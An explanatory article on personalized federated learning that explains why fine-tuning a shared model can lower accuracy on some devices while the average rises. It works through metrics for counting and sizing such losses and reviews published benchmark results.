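# Why personalized federated learning can make some devices worse off while the average improves

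## How federated models are trained and then personalized

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many devices hold, without pooling the data in one place. Each device can then personalize the shared model by adapting it to its own data. Phone keyboards are the best-known use of both steps. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, predicts the next word as the user types. Google's help page *Learn how Gboard gets better* lists "Improve for everyone" as the setting for federated learning and "Personalize for you" as the setting for personalization.

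Now picture a phone on which the second step goes wrong. The keyboard has trained on its owner's own messages, and its next-word suggestions are right less often than before, even though phones in general have improved. Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization*, looked for such cases on real phones. They took a next-word model that 1.5 million phones had trained together, let each phone in the experiment train a copy further on its owner's stored text, and compared the copy with the original on text they had held back. With the best settings, average accuracy rose from 16.6% to 19.0%, and 47% of users gained at least 2 percentage points (pp, the unit for differences between two percentages). Bigger training steps spread the results out in both directions, with more phones making large gains and more phones at the losing end. When the team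 combined big steps with very small batches of text, a large portion of users got a worse model than the one they had started with. (Nobody had to type with it, since the experiment only measured accuracy in the background.)

### One round of federated averaging

The standard training method is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced together with the term "federated learning". A "device" can be any participant with its own data, a hospital as much as a phone; papers often say "client". Training runs in rounds, and Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

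1. The server picks a sample of the devices that are available. A phone usually qualifies only while it is charging, idle and on unmetered Wi-Fi.
2. Each of these devices downloads the current shared model, also called the global model.
3. Each device trains its copy on its own data by stochastic gradient descent. That means taking a small batch of examples, computing which change in the model's parameters would reduce the error on them, moving the parameters a little that way, and repeating.
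4. The devices send their results back, and the server averages them, usually giving more weight to devices with more examples.
5. The server uses the average to update the shared model, and the next round begins.

A phone federation might contain a million to ten billion devices. Typically 50 to 5,000 of them take part in each round, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, which last one to ten days in total.

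Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks doesn't always produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit recognizers, each on its own 600 images, and averaged their parameters. The average was a bad model when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either network. Federated averaging always uses a shared start, because step 2 gives every device in the round the same parameters.

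What the procedure tries to minimize is a weighted average of the devices' losses:

F(w) = Σᵢ (Nᵢ / N) · Fᵢ(w)

Here w is the parameters of the shared model, Nᵢ is the number of training examples on device i, N is the total across all devices, and Fᵢ(w) is the device's loss, the average error of w on that device's examples. Weighting each device's loss by Nᵢ/N makes F the average loss over every example in the federation, as if the data were pooled.

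The objective weights each device in proportion to its data, so training can make the model worse for a device with little data. Suppose one device has 900 examples and another has 100, and a change to the model's parameters w lowers the loss by 0.1 on the first and raises it by 0.5 on the second. The weighted average loss falls by 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04, so the change improves the objective even though the second device is worse off.

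Federated learning is often summarized as "the data never leave the device", which is accurate for the original design, where devices sent only model updates. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newer system for Gboard, in which phones upload their training data in encrypted form to secure server hardware that will decrypt them only for programs on a public list. Google still calls this federated learning, under a revised definition based on the device's control over its data rather than on where the computation happens. Like the original design, the newer system produces one shared model.

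### Why one model cannot suit every device

Each phone's data come from one person's habits, so data distributions differ between devices. These differences are called heterogeneity. If every device instead held a random sample from the same source, the weighted average would be fairly harmless, because each Fᵢ would be a noisy copy of F.

Avent and colleagues classify heterogeneity by what differs between devices. The inputs can differ, as when two people write the same word with different slants and stroke widths. The frequency of each answer can differ, as when one demographic constantly uses an emoji that another never uses. The right answer to the same input can also differ from person to person. *Survey of Personalization Techniques for Federated Learning* (Kulkarni, Kulkarni and Pant, 2020) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "I live in ...", which a keyboard should complete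 differently for each owner. Some devices also have far more data than others.

Conflicting right answers are what really rule out a single model. As long as an "a" is an "a" for everybody, one model can in principle learn all the slants. But if the model sees only the words "I live in", no amount of extra capacity will make it suggest Leeds to one owner and Lagos to another. (It could do so if it saw more. Avent and colleagues point out that a shared model can make quite personal predictions if its input includes context about the user, such as the words they type most. Few public datasets contain that sort of context, which has held the idea back.)

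The local-only model is the opposite extreme from the shared model: a device trains it on its own data without taking part in the federation. When heterogeneity is severe enough, the local-only model easily outperforms the shared one. For example, if all the examples on any one device have the same label, but the label differs between devices, the task may be very hard for a shared model, while a local-only model gets every example right by always predicting its device's label. But most devices don't have enough data to train a decent model from scratch. Personalization is meant to combine general knowledge from the federation with particulars from the device.

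### Many phones or a few institutions

That balance depends on how much data a device has, which differs enormously between federations. *Cross-device* federations consist of phones and similar devices, while *cross-silo* federations consist of organizations, such as hospitals with medical records or banks looking for fraud. Each phone tends to hold less data than an institution. According to *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021), cross-device federations can easily have millions of participants or more, while cross-silo federations may have as few as two and more often have dozens or hundreds.

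*Motley* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for personalized federated learning, includes public datasets of both types, those split across devices and those split across institutions. One uses posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, as a stand-in for keyboard text, with each user representing a phone. It has about 380,000 users, who average 397 examples each with a standard deviation of 1,279. A standard deviation more than three times the mean implies that a few users write a great deal and many write very little. Among the institutional datasets, one for medical imaging has nine participants averaging 5,405 examples. Institutions don't always have more data than individual users, though. The benchmark also includes a dataset of 139 schools, which average 111 examples each, far fewer than the Stack Overflow users.

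The two settings also differ in how often participants take part in training. Institutions usually take part in every round, so each can keep a personal model and improve it throughout training. A phone may take part once or never. Many phones first receive the shared model after training ends, and a method that relies on a device having saved information from an earlier round will work badly for these phones.

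### Ways to personalize

The simplest method is fine-tuning. The device trains the finished shared model further on local data, usually for a few passes at most, and uses the result. Wang and colleagues did this with the keyboard. It suits phones well because the device doesn't have to store anything from earlier rounds.

Plain fine-tuning has nothing that holds the copy near the model it came from, other than stopping early. A proximal penalty supplies that: it is an extra cost that grows with the squared distance between the personalized parameters and the shared ones. In the version by Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, device i looks for personal parameters vᵢ that minimize

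Fᵢ(vᵢ) + (λ/2) · ‖vᵢ − w*‖²

where w* is the best shared model and λ sets the strength of the pull. At λ = 0 the penalty vanishes and the device is training a local-only model; as λ grows towards infinity, vᵢ is forced back to w*.

A close relative is pFedMe, from Dinh, Tran and Nguyen (2020), in *Personalized Federated Learning with Moreau Envelopes*. It uses the same penalty but chooses the shared parameters differently:

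minimize over w: (1/n) Σᵢ min over vᵢ of [ Fᵢ(vᵢ) + (λ/2) · ‖vᵢ − w‖² ]

where n is the number of devices. In Ditto, the shared model is whatever ordinary federated training produces, and the personal models have no influence on it. In pFedMe, w is the reference point that makes the *personalized* models do well on average, after each has moved away from it. Dinh and colleagues note that a large λ can benefit devices with unreliable data, while a small one helps devices with plenty of useful data. That is a little awkward, since their formula has a single λ for everybody.

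Both of these methods personalize every parameter, and a device has to store two full models. Pillutla, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning with Partial Model Personalization*, study the alternative, partial personalization, which splits the model into shared parameters u and personal parameters vᵢ and minimizes

Σᵢ αᵢ Fᵢ(u, vᵢ)

with αᵢ the weight of device i, for instance Nᵢ/N. The device trains both parts and sends only u to the server. Which part to make personal depends on where the heterogeneity is. Personal input layers make sense for speech recognition, where accents and voices differ but the written language doesn't. Personal output layers make sense for next-word prediction, where people differ in what they would say next. A third choice is adapters, small modules that the designer inserts into an otherwise shared model. An adapter adds a correction to the signal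 passing through the network, so if all its parameters are zero it does nothing. Adapters can be tiny: in a Stack Overflow experiment, personalizing 1.2% of the parameters this way captured 72% of the average accuracy gain from personalizing all of them.

Retraining an entire large language model on each device would take too many resources, so federated fine-tuning normally trains small add-on modules called adapters. *FedSDR* (2026) calls such techniques the standard, particularly LoRA, which trains small matrices alongside the model's existing weights. Some designs give each device one shared adapter and one personal one. *Task-Centric Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes another class of methods, which train one model for each cluster of similar devices rather than one for each device.

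It is also possible to personalize without changing any of the shared model's parameters. In the method of Marfoq, Neglia and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Federated Learning through Local Memorization*, a device runs each of its examples through the shared model once and stores the network's internal representation of it next to the right answer. For a new input x, the device finds the stored examples with the most similar representations, lets them vote on the answer (closer ones count for more), and blends the vote with the shared model's prediction:

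prediction(x) = a · neighbours(x) + (1 − a) · shared(x)

The device tunes the weight a, between 0 and 1, on local data that it has kept out of the store.

Most of these methods have a setting that gives the device the shared model back: zero fine-tuning steps, a very large λ, or a value of *a* near 0. Their design therefore doesn't force any device to end up worse off. A device ends up worse off when its model moves away from the shared model in a direction, or by a distance, that its data seemed to justify but that turns out to be wrong.

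### Training accuracy, test accuracy and overfitting

Training accuracy is the share of correct predictions on the examples a model has trained on. Test accuracy is the same share on examples held back from training, so it indicates how the model will do on whatever its owner types next. A flexible model with few examples can overfit, which means it raises its training accuracy without raising its test accuracy, by learning accidental patterns in those examples that won't recur.

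A keyboard model can overfit when it is personalized on one phone. The model in the Gboard experiment has 1.4 million parameters, while a phone may have only a few thousand words of stored text. If the owner spent the past fortnight arranging a wedding, further training will make the model better at predicting "caterer" and "marquee". That improves its predictions on the stored text but may not help after the wedding. The shared model is much less exposed to this problem because one person's fortnight has little effect among 1.5 million phones. Kulkarni and colleagues describe overfitting as a problem of personalization, especially for devices with small datasets, and warn against retraining on local data for too long. In their main comparison of settings, Wang and colleagues stopped training on each phone after roughly 5,000 words or a single pass through its text, whichever came first.

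Detecting overfitting requires holding back some of the device's own data for testing, and the choice of data affects whether the test works. Wang and colleagues trained on the oldest 80% of each phone's text and tested on the newest 20%, which matches how a keyboard uses past text to predict what comes next. For phone-like datasets, Wu and colleagues set aside whole devices that weren't used to train the shared model, then used half of each device's examples for personalizing and half for testing. They could split by date only on Stack Overflow, because the other phone-like datasets don't record time. A random split puts messages about the same wedding in both halves, so a model that has overfitted to the wedding will still pass the test.

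## What it means for a device to be hurt, and how it is measured

Once a device has held back some of its examples, it can test both models on them. Write Gᵢ for the share of test examples that device i gets right with the shared model, and Pᵢ for the share it gets right with its personalized model. The device's accuracy change is

Δᵢ = Pᵢ − Gᵢ

and a hurt device is one with Δᵢ below zero. When n devices run the test, the share of devices hurt is

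H = (number of devices with Δᵢ < 0) / n

A phone whose next-word suggestions go from 18% right to 16% right has an accuracy change of −2 pp and adds one to the count. A phone that drops by 0.1 pp also adds one, so H needs some indication of the size of the losses next to it. (Some of the losses in any such count are also just chance, because each device tests on a limited number of examples.)

Research papers use words like "harm", "unfairness" and "negative transfer" loosely, and they can mean any of four things:

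- **Loss against the shared model:** Pᵢ is below Gᵢ.
- **Loss against the local-only model, or negative transfer:** Pᵢ is below Lᵢ, the accuracy that device i reaches by training alone.
- **Unequal accuracy:** the values P₁, ..., Pₙ lie far apart.
- **Low accuracy on the worst devices:** the smallest of those values are very small.

Both kinds of loss compare how the same device performs under two different models. Researchers can measure unequal accuracy and low accuracy from the personalized models alone, without a shared model for comparison. A device can therefore lose accuracy while accuracy across the group becomes more equal. Inequality can also grow even when every device gains accuracy.

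### The shared model or the local-only model

Mueller and Street (2026), in *Graph-Based Dynamic Expert Selection for Personalized Federated Learning*, define a device's gain from collaboration as Pᵢ − Lᵢ, and negative transfer as a gain below zero. They compare with the local-only model because the device would have that model if it had stayed out of the federation. Their measure is therefore useful for deciding whether to join, while the accuracy change Δᵢ is useful later, for deciding whether to switch from the shared model to a personalized one.

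A personalized model can easily be better than the shared model but worse than the device's local-only model, or the reverse. Suppose a hospital gets 85% accuracy with its local-only model, 80% with the shared model and 83% with a personalized one. Personalization gains it 3 pp over the shared model, but it still suffers negative transfer of 2 pp relative to its local-only model. A phone with very little data might get 55% alone, 80% with the shared model and 75% after personalization. It is a hurt device because personalization lowered its accuracy by 5 pp from the shared model, although it is still 20 pp better off than it would be outside the federation.

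*Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation* (2020) uses both baselines, the local-only model and the shared model, and gets different results from them. Participants who already had accurate local-only models gained nothing from the shared model but did gain from an adapted version of it. Other papers use only one baseline, and it isn't always clear which one from the name of the metric. For example, "relative accuracy" in *Can Fair Federated Learning reduce the need for Personalisation?* (2023) means the difference from the local-only model.

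*New Metrics to Evaluate the Performance and Fairness of Personalized Federated Learning* (Divi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an invented example in which the two baselines lead to very different counts. It compares several personalization methods across nine phone users. The method with the best average reaches 79.3%, against 76.8% for the shared model. Two users gain 25 and 23 pp, while the other seven lose between 1 and 8 pp. All nine still do better than with their local-only models. Seven of the nine devices are therefore hurt relative to the shared model, even though there are no cases of negative transfer, which is measured against the local-only models.

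Divi and colleagues deal with the choice of baseline by using whichever is better for each device:

Fᵢ = Pᵢ − max(Gᵢ, Lᵢ)

They call this the quantum of improvement. It is positive only if the personalized model beats both alternatives, a demanding but sensible standard for judging whether a method was worth the effort. It can't be used to count hurt devices, though, because it can be negative even when personalization improved on the shared model, as it did for the hospital above (Fᵢ = −2 pp).

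The same caution applies to the share of devices that beat both baselines. *PLayer-FL*, a paper on choosing which layers of a network to share, reports this share for seven datasets. On skin-lesion images from four hospitals, none of the eight competing methods got any hospital above both baselines in accuracy. The median accuracy was 68.9% for the local-only models and 66.4% for the shared model, so it is more likely that the local-only models were hard to beat than that the methods did widespread damage.

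### Spread, Jain's index and the lowest decile

Measures of inequality work on the whole list of accuracies at once. The commonest is the spread, usually the standard deviation:

s = √[ (1/n) Σᵢ (Pᵢ − P̄)² ]

where P̄ is the mean accuracy over devices. Some papers report the variance, s², which ranks methods in the same order.

Jain's index comes from computer networking. Jain and Chiu, in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation*, proposed it for judging how evenly a system shares out a resource. If user i receives xᵢ, the index is

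J = (Σᵢ xᵢ)² / (n · Σᵢ xᵢ²)

Jain's fairness index, J, equals 1 when everyone receives the same amount. Its lowest value for n users is 1/n, as *A Mood Value for Fair Resource Allocations* (2017) notes, reached when one user receives everything. If a tenth of the users split the resource equally and the rest get nothing, J is 0.10. Jain and Chiu describe such a system as unfair to 90% of its users.

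That reading doesn't carry over to accuracy, because almost every device gets some predictions right. The index can be written as J = 1 / (1 + (s/x̄)²), where x̄ is the mean and s is the standard deviation, so it depends only on the spread relative to the mean. With a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 8.2 percentage points, J is about 0.99. Most realistic sets of accuracies give a J just below 1, so a change in the second decimal place can reflect a large difference in relative spread.

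The usual measure for the worst devices is the lowest decile of accuracy. *pFL-Bench* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of more than 20 method variants, sorts the n devices by accuracy and reports the accuracy at position n/10 from the bottom, rounded down. With 200 devices, that is the 20th worst. It skips the devices below that position because the very worst results tend to come from devices with very little data and are especially noisy. The minimum is fragile because it can depend on so few examples. In one setting of *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026), which judges methods by their worst device, the device with the least data has roughly twenty examples.

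With fewer than ten devices, the rounding leaves no device to report, and papers on small federations tend to give the minimum anyway. Among other variants, *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (2019) reports accuracy for the worst 10% of devices, and *Local Performance vs. Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) counts the devices that fall short of a fixed accuracy level. None of these measures shows whether a device at the bottom was better off before.

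### Three devices and two outcomes

Take three devices that score 60%, 70% and 80% with the shared model, and two possible results of personalizing it.

| | Shared model | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device 1 | 60 | 75 | 62 |
| Device 2 | 70 | 78 | 75 |
| Device 3 | 80 | 79 | 92 |
| Mean accuracy | 70.0 | 77.3 | 76.3 |
| Spread of accuracies | 8.2 | 1.7 | 12.3 |
| Jain's index of accuracies | 0.987 | 0.9995 | 0.975 |
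| Lowest accuracy | 60 | 75 | 62 |
| Devices hurt | – | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Spread of accuracy changes | – | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| Jain's index of accuracy changes | – | 0.56 | 0.70 |

Outcome A is better by the mean, the spread, Jain's index of accuracies and the lowest accuracy, but outcome B is better by the number of devices hurt. Every device gains accuracy in outcome B, yet its spread is even worse than without personalization.

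One could still reasonably prefer outcome A, where device 1 gains 15 pp and device 3 loses only 1 pp. Whether that gain justifies the loss is a moral question that statistics can't settle. But the upper rows of the table don't show that one device gained while another lost.

Suppose instead that personalization swapped the results of devices 1 and 3, so that the scores became 80, 70 and 60. Device 3 would have lost 20 pp, but the mean, the spread, Jain's index and the lowest accuracy would not change. These measures depend only on the accuracies, not on which device each one belongs to, so they can't show a loss that another device's gain makes up for.

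Published summary statistics are occasionally enough to prove that a device was hurt. *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on images of the digestive tract, divided among five simulated hospitals. Federated averaging gave a mean score of 86.0%, with a spread of 2.3 percentage points (pp) and a minimum of 82.2%. Ditto, the proximal-penalty method, raised the mean to 92.4%, but its spread was 7.2 pp and its minimum was 80.7%. Since every hospital scored at least 82.2% with federated averaging, the one that scored 80.7% with Ditto lost at least 1.5 pp, while the mean rose by over 6 pp.

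If the minimum accuracy falls, at least one device must have lost accuracy, but the minimum can rise even when devices that started with higher accuracy get worse, as outcome A illustrates.

### Equal accuracies or equal gains

The last two rows of the table show that outcome A has more equal accuracies, but outcome B has more equal *changes* in accuracy. This happens because outcome A gives the largest gain to the device that started with the lowest accuracy, which makes the gains unequal but brings the devices' accuracies closer together.

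Both versions are in use under the name of fairness. In *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, which is about training a single shared model, a model counts as fairer if its accuracies are more uniform across devices. Divi and colleagues took over several of that paper's measures and applied them to improvements, on the view that a fair method gives everybody a similar benefit. They propose nine metrics in all, each computed from the improvements Fᵢ. Five describe performance:

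- the percentage of devices with Fᵢ above zero;
- the median and the average improvement among devices that improved;
- the median and the average decrease among devices that got worse.

The remaining four are for fairness:

- the variance of the improvements, where lower is fairer;
- Jain's index of the improvements;
- their cosine similarity to a list of equal numbers, which is the mean of the Fᵢ divided by the square root of the mean of the Fᵢ²;
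- their entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is device i's share of the total improvement. It is highest when all the shares are equal.

The average improvement among devices that improved can be misleading because it leaves out the devices that did not. If the local-only models of the three devices are all worse than the shared model, then Fᵢ equals Δᵢ, and this average is 11.5 pp in outcome A and 6.3 pp in outcome B. Outcome A looks nearly twice as good, partly because device 3 is excluded. The average can also rise as a method gets worse. If device 1 in outcome B lost 2 pp instead of gaining 2 pp, it would no longer be counted, and the average would rise from 6.3 to 8.5 pp. The metric is only informative alongside the percentage of devices that improved and the size of the decreases, which is presumably why the proposal includes all three.

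Two of the fairness metrics also overlap, because Jain's index is the square of the cosine similarity. They rank methods identically whenever the average improvement is positive. Both measure spread relative to the mean, whereas variance does not depend on the mean. This difference affected the results when Divi and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. On one split of the data, Per-FedAvg had the lowest variance of improvements, but PersFL was fairest on the other three metrics. PersFL's average improvement was larger (36.9 pp against 22.0 pp for Per-FedAvg), so it could have a larger spread and still score as fairer on relative measures.

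Losses cause a more serious problem. If every device loses 5 pp, Jain's index of the changes is 1, a perfect score, because squaring removes the sign. Entropy can't be calculated when only some changes are negative, because a negative share has no logarithm. Divi and colleagues anticipated this and proposed applying the metrics separately to the devices that improve and the devices that get worse. They didn't need to do so, because all ten devices improved under all four methods on all three splits. This isn't surprising, since the shared model's average accuracy was between 45% and 49%, which left devices little room to do worse.

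*PLayer-FL* also mixes the two versions. It credits its fairness score to Divi and colleagues, but its formula is the variance of the devices' *performance*, while theirs was the variance of improvements. For the three devices above, the two formulas rank outcomes A and B in opposite orders.

### Averages that hide small devices

The mean across devices can count each device equally, as in the table, or weight each device by its number of examples, as federated averaging does in training.

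Suppose devices 1 and 2 have 1,000 examples each and device 3 has 8,000. The shared model's weighted average is then 0.1 × 60 + 0.1 × 70 + 0.8 × 80 = 77%. In a third possible outcome, the devices score 50, 60 and 84%. Devices 1 and 2 each lose 10 pp and the equal average falls from 70% to 64.7%, but the weighted average rises to 78.2%. A paper that reported only the weighted average would describe this outcome as an improvement.

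*pFL-Bench* reports a similar case. One of the benchmark's tasks is to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with the sentences divided very unevenly among 50 simulated devices. A table in the paper compares FedProx with and without fine-tuning on each device. FedProx is a variant of federated averaging that discourages local training from moving far from the shared model.

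| Accuracy on film reviews | FedProx | FedProx with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by examples | 74.4% | 79.9% |
| Average over devices | 72.3% | 58.7% |
| Spread | 22.0 pp | 37.6 pp |
| Lowest decile | 43.5% | 4.2% |

Fine-tuning raises weighted average accuracy by more than 5 percentage points but lowers the average device's accuracy by more than 13. Devices near the bottom of the distribution end up with accuracy close to zero.

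The numbers are rough because, by the benchmark's stated proportions, a device of average size has only about 18 test sentences. Smaller devices have fewer, so a single sentence can move a device's score by several points. Chen and colleagues also tuned the settings of the two versions separately, so they compared two finished systems rather than one shared model and its fine-tuned copies. Even so, the averages differ too much to treat the choice of weights as a technicality. Chen and colleagues found that the equal average was usually the lower of the two across the benchmark, and took this as a sign of bias in how the field evaluates its methods.

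### Examples newly right and newly wrong

An accuracy change is itself a net figure. On any one device, the personalized model gets some examples right that the shared model got wrong, and gets others wrong that the shared model got right. If Rᵢ is the share of test examples that are newly right and Wᵢ is the share that are newly wrong, then

Δᵢ = Rᵢ − Wᵢ

The change in a device's accuracy is exactly the share of examples that only the new model gets right minus the share that only the baseline gets right, because examples that both get right cancel in the subtraction. Mueller and Street introduced these two shares to personalized federated learning as the positive and negative flip rates, to compare how different methods achieve their gains. Their baseline is the local-only model, so the difference between the rates is the gain from collaboration. With the shared model as the baseline, the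 same subtraction gives the change in accuracy relative to that model.

Device 3 in outcome A went from 80% to 79%. On 100 test examples, that could mean one newly wrong and none newly right, or 16 newly wrong and 15 newly right. In the first case, the personalized model is nearly a copy of the shared one. In the second, the two models are good at different things, and a device that always used the correct model when either was right would get 79 + 16 = 95% right. Mueller and Street use this hypothetical perfect choice to calculate how much more accuracy a method could have achieved, which equals the share of examples newly wrong.

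A device that gains accuracy overall can still get many examples wrong that it used to get right. Device 2 in outcome A gained 8 pp, which might be 20 examples newly right and 12 newly wrong. On a keyboard, those 12 would be words it no longer suggests correctly, and the owner may well notice them more than the 20. That doesn't mean a method should aim for Wᵢ = 0, since keeping the shared model achieves that on every device but improves none of them.

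### Measuring without seeing the data

Researchers with a benchmark hold all the data themselves and can compute any of these measures. In a real federation the test examples stay on the device, so the device has to do the measuring. Wang and colleagues built a way to do this for their 2019 keyboard experiment. The server sends a phone the shared model with instructions for training it, and the phone then does five things:

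1. It splits its stored text into a training part and a test part.
2. It tests the shared model on the test part.
3. It fine-tunes the model on the training part.
4. It tests the personalized model on the same test part.
5. It works out the change in accuracy and uploads it.

The server sorts the changes into a histogram: so many phones lost between 2 and 4 pp, so many lost between 0 and 2 pp, and so on. Everything to the left of zero is a hurt device, so H can be read straight off the chart, along with the size of the losses, and nobody at Google needs to see a word that anybody typed. The reports also included the accuracies before and after, which allowed the team to compare phones where the shared model had worked badly with phones where it had worked well. (The former gained more.)

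The histogram matters because readers can infer little about individual phones from the average. Over the nine combinations of settings in the experiment, the mean change ran from −1.9 pp to +2.4 pp. Even with the best combination, only 47% of users gained at least 2 pp. The other 53% gained less, stayed level or lost accuracy. The text gives no percentage for those who lost accuracy, although a histogram is ideal for counting them.

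In one comparison in the study, larger training steps gave a lower mean gain than smaller ones (1.5 pp against 1.8 pp), but more users gained over 2 pp (39% against 29%). This suggests that the best setting can depend on whether we judge by the mean gain or by the distribution of gains. The batch size is 20 in the text but 10 in the figure caption, so the means and the percentages may not come from the same runs.

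The histograms leave out phones that rarely meet the conditions for taking part in a round, and they describe a small next-word model from 2019. Developers now personalize foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that can write text or answer questions. Oh and Bui (2026) argue in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* that the privacy protections of federated learning prevent the server from detecting when this personalization goes wrong.

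Oh and Bui give two reasons why a server can miss harm to individual devices. The first is secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that gives the server only the combined update from many devices, hiding any single update that might have shown a device's model was deteriorating. The second is averaging. If 1% of devices lose 20 pp and the rest gain 2 pp, the mean still rises by almost 1.8 pp, so a server that monitors only the mean will not detect the losses. Oh and Bui also reviewed twelve benchmarks, six federated and six centralized, for their coverage of six types of failure. They rated PFLlib, a benchmark made for personalized federated learning, as covering none of the six, though they admit their ratings are partly subjective.

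This argument has two limits when applied to hurt devices. The paper defines fairness collapse, the type of failure closest to this subject, as a large rise in the spread of accuracies across devices from the original pretrained model to the federation's averaged model. A rise in spread like the one in outcome B would count towards fairness collapse even though every device gained, while outcome A would not count even though a device was hurt. The paper is also conceptual and has no experiments to show how often such failures occur.

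Second, the keyboard study had already got around the obstacle, at least for accuracy. Secure aggregation hides individual messages but reveals their sum, which is enough to build a histogram. Each phone can send a row of zeros with a single 1 in the column for its own accuracy change. Adding up the rows gives the server the full distribution without revealing any phone's result. Oh and Bui themselves call for audits that use aggregate signals of this kind. The lack of reporting on how accuracy changes across devices is therefore mostly due to not collecting the data.

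Their case is stronger where a device can't check its own outputs. A keyboard can compare its prediction with the next word the owner types. An assistant that drafts emails or answers medical questions has no correct answers on the phone to compare with, so if personalization has made its answers less truthful, the phone has no error count to upload.

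## How many devices lose accuracy, and how much of that is chance

In 2022, two groups of researchers used public datasets to count the devices that lost accuracy after personalization. Pillutla and colleagues found losses for 256 of 1,000 Stack Overflow users. Wu and colleagues, using their Motley benchmark, found that fine-tuning reduced accuracy on 0 to 40% of devices, depending on the dataset. These experiments showed that personalization can raise average accuracy while lowering it on a sizeable minority of devices. It is harder to say how many of those devices really got a worse model, because when a device compares two models on a few hundred examples, the better one will sometimes score lower by chance.

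### One in four Stack Overflow users

Pillutla and colleagues compared ways of personalizing a model on four tasks: predicting the next word in Stack Overflow posts, recognizing landmarks in photos, recognizing handwritten characters, and transcribing speech. Each device held one real person's data, such as the photos one contributor uploaded to Wikipedia. The team trained a shared model, then personalized all or part of it. On the three tasks scored by accuracy, average accuracy rose with every method they tried.

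| Average test accuracy | Next word (1,000 devices) | Landmarks (823 devices) | Characters (1,114 devices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 23.82% | 51.43% | 93.18% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 25.20% | 62.85% | 94.13% |
| Personal output layer | 25.05% | 56.64% | 93.57% |
| Personal adapters | 24.82% | 66.41% | 94.13% |

These averages weight each device by its number of test examples, so the smallest devices barely affect them.

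Personalization raised training accuracy on every device, but it lowered test accuracy on some, both when the team fine-tuned the whole next-word model and when they personalized only its output layer. The landmark task showed similar trends.

The count of 256 comes from one version of the next-word experiment, with a personal output layer and no dropout, which is the baseline for a test of dropout. The "output layer" in this model is the last of four transformer blocks and has about 0.8 million of the 5.7 million parameters. For full fine-tuning, Pillutla and colleagues show the accuracy losses in a plot.

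The count also reflects changes to the shared layers, not only local adaptation. In the version with a personal output layer, the devices trained for another 500 rounds after the shared model was complete, updating both the shared layers and their personal output layers. So a device could lose accuracy because the shared layers had changed, even if its own output layer suited it well.

Pillutla and colleagues wrote that earlier work had overlooked the problem. That is nearly right, although Google's keyboard experiment had found some phones with worse models three years earlier. No count of those phones was published.

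They also plotted each device's accuracy change against its number of training examples. Most of the losses were on devices with few examples, but so were many of the largest gains. One reason could be that training on few examples changes the model erratically, sometimes helping and sometimes not. However, a device with few training examples usually has few test examples too, which makes its score erratic regardless of the model. In the landmark task, the team kept everyone with at least 50 photos and used half of each person's photos for testing. The smallest test sets therefore had about 25 photos, so one photo changed the score by 4 percentage points.

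### From none to 40% in Motley

On four phone-like datasets, Wu and colleagues counted the devices hurt by two of the methods they tested, fine-tuning and the nearest-neighbour method of Marfoq and colleagues. One of the datasets, TedMulti, consists of transcripts of TED talks in English and Spanish.

| Dataset and task | Average accuracy, shared model | Average accuracy, fine-tuned | Hurt by fine-tuning | Hurt by nearest neighbours |
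|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, handwritten characters | 84.4% | 90.3% | 5.2% | 19.8% |
| Stack Overflow, next word | 26.9% | 28.2% | 14% | 23.6% |
| Landmarks, photos | 56.4% | 77.3% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| TedMulti, next word | 16.0% | 16.2% | 40% | 34.4% |

The nearest-neighbour method also raised average accuracy on all four datasets, to 87.6%, 27.5%, 73.5% and 16.2%. Compared with fine-tuning, it hurt many more devices on EMNIST and Stack Overflow, the same share on Landmarks, and somewhat fewer on TedMulti.

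The share of devices that lose accuracy mostly depends on how much there was to gain. On EMNIST and Landmarks, where fine-tuning added 6 and 21 percentage points on average, about one device in twenty lost accuracy. On TedMulti, where it added 0.2 points, two in five did. If fine-tuning had only shuffled the predictions without improving them, close to half of the devices would have lost accuracy, so the 40% on TedMulti mainly means that fine-tuning did very little on this dataset.

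The spread of accuracies also fell, from 10 to 6 percentage points on EMNIST and from 16 to 11 on Landmarks, so by the usual measure of fairness both results are improvements with no downside.

The percentages come from fairly small groups. The published settings use 100 devices per evaluation on EMNIST, 200 on Stack Overflow, 96 on Landmarks and 117 on TedMulti, so 5.6% on Landmarks is five or six devices. All the figures are averages over five runs. The share of devices hurt by fine-tuning had a standard deviation between runs of 0.7 percentage points on EMNIST, 2.4 on Stack Overflow and Landmarks, and 4.8 on TedMulti.

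Motley's three institutional datasets gave equally varied results. Fine-tuning hurt 4.4% of 23 roadside vehicle sensors, which is one sensor. It increased the prediction error at 33% of 139 schools, and at none of nine groups of brain scans, each from one scanner manufacturer. With nearest neighbours the shares were 22.6%, 37.4% and 37.8%, although the average improved on all three datasets. So having plenty of data doesn't rule out losses: the scanner groups average more than 5,000 images each. (With nine groups, though, the last figure jumped around a lot, with a standard deviation of 16.8 pp between runs.)

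The high number of hurt schools, for example, may mean little. Wu and colleagues note that most of them had only borderline changes. A school has 111 students on average and the team tested on 15% of them, so a typical school's result is based on about 17 exam scores.

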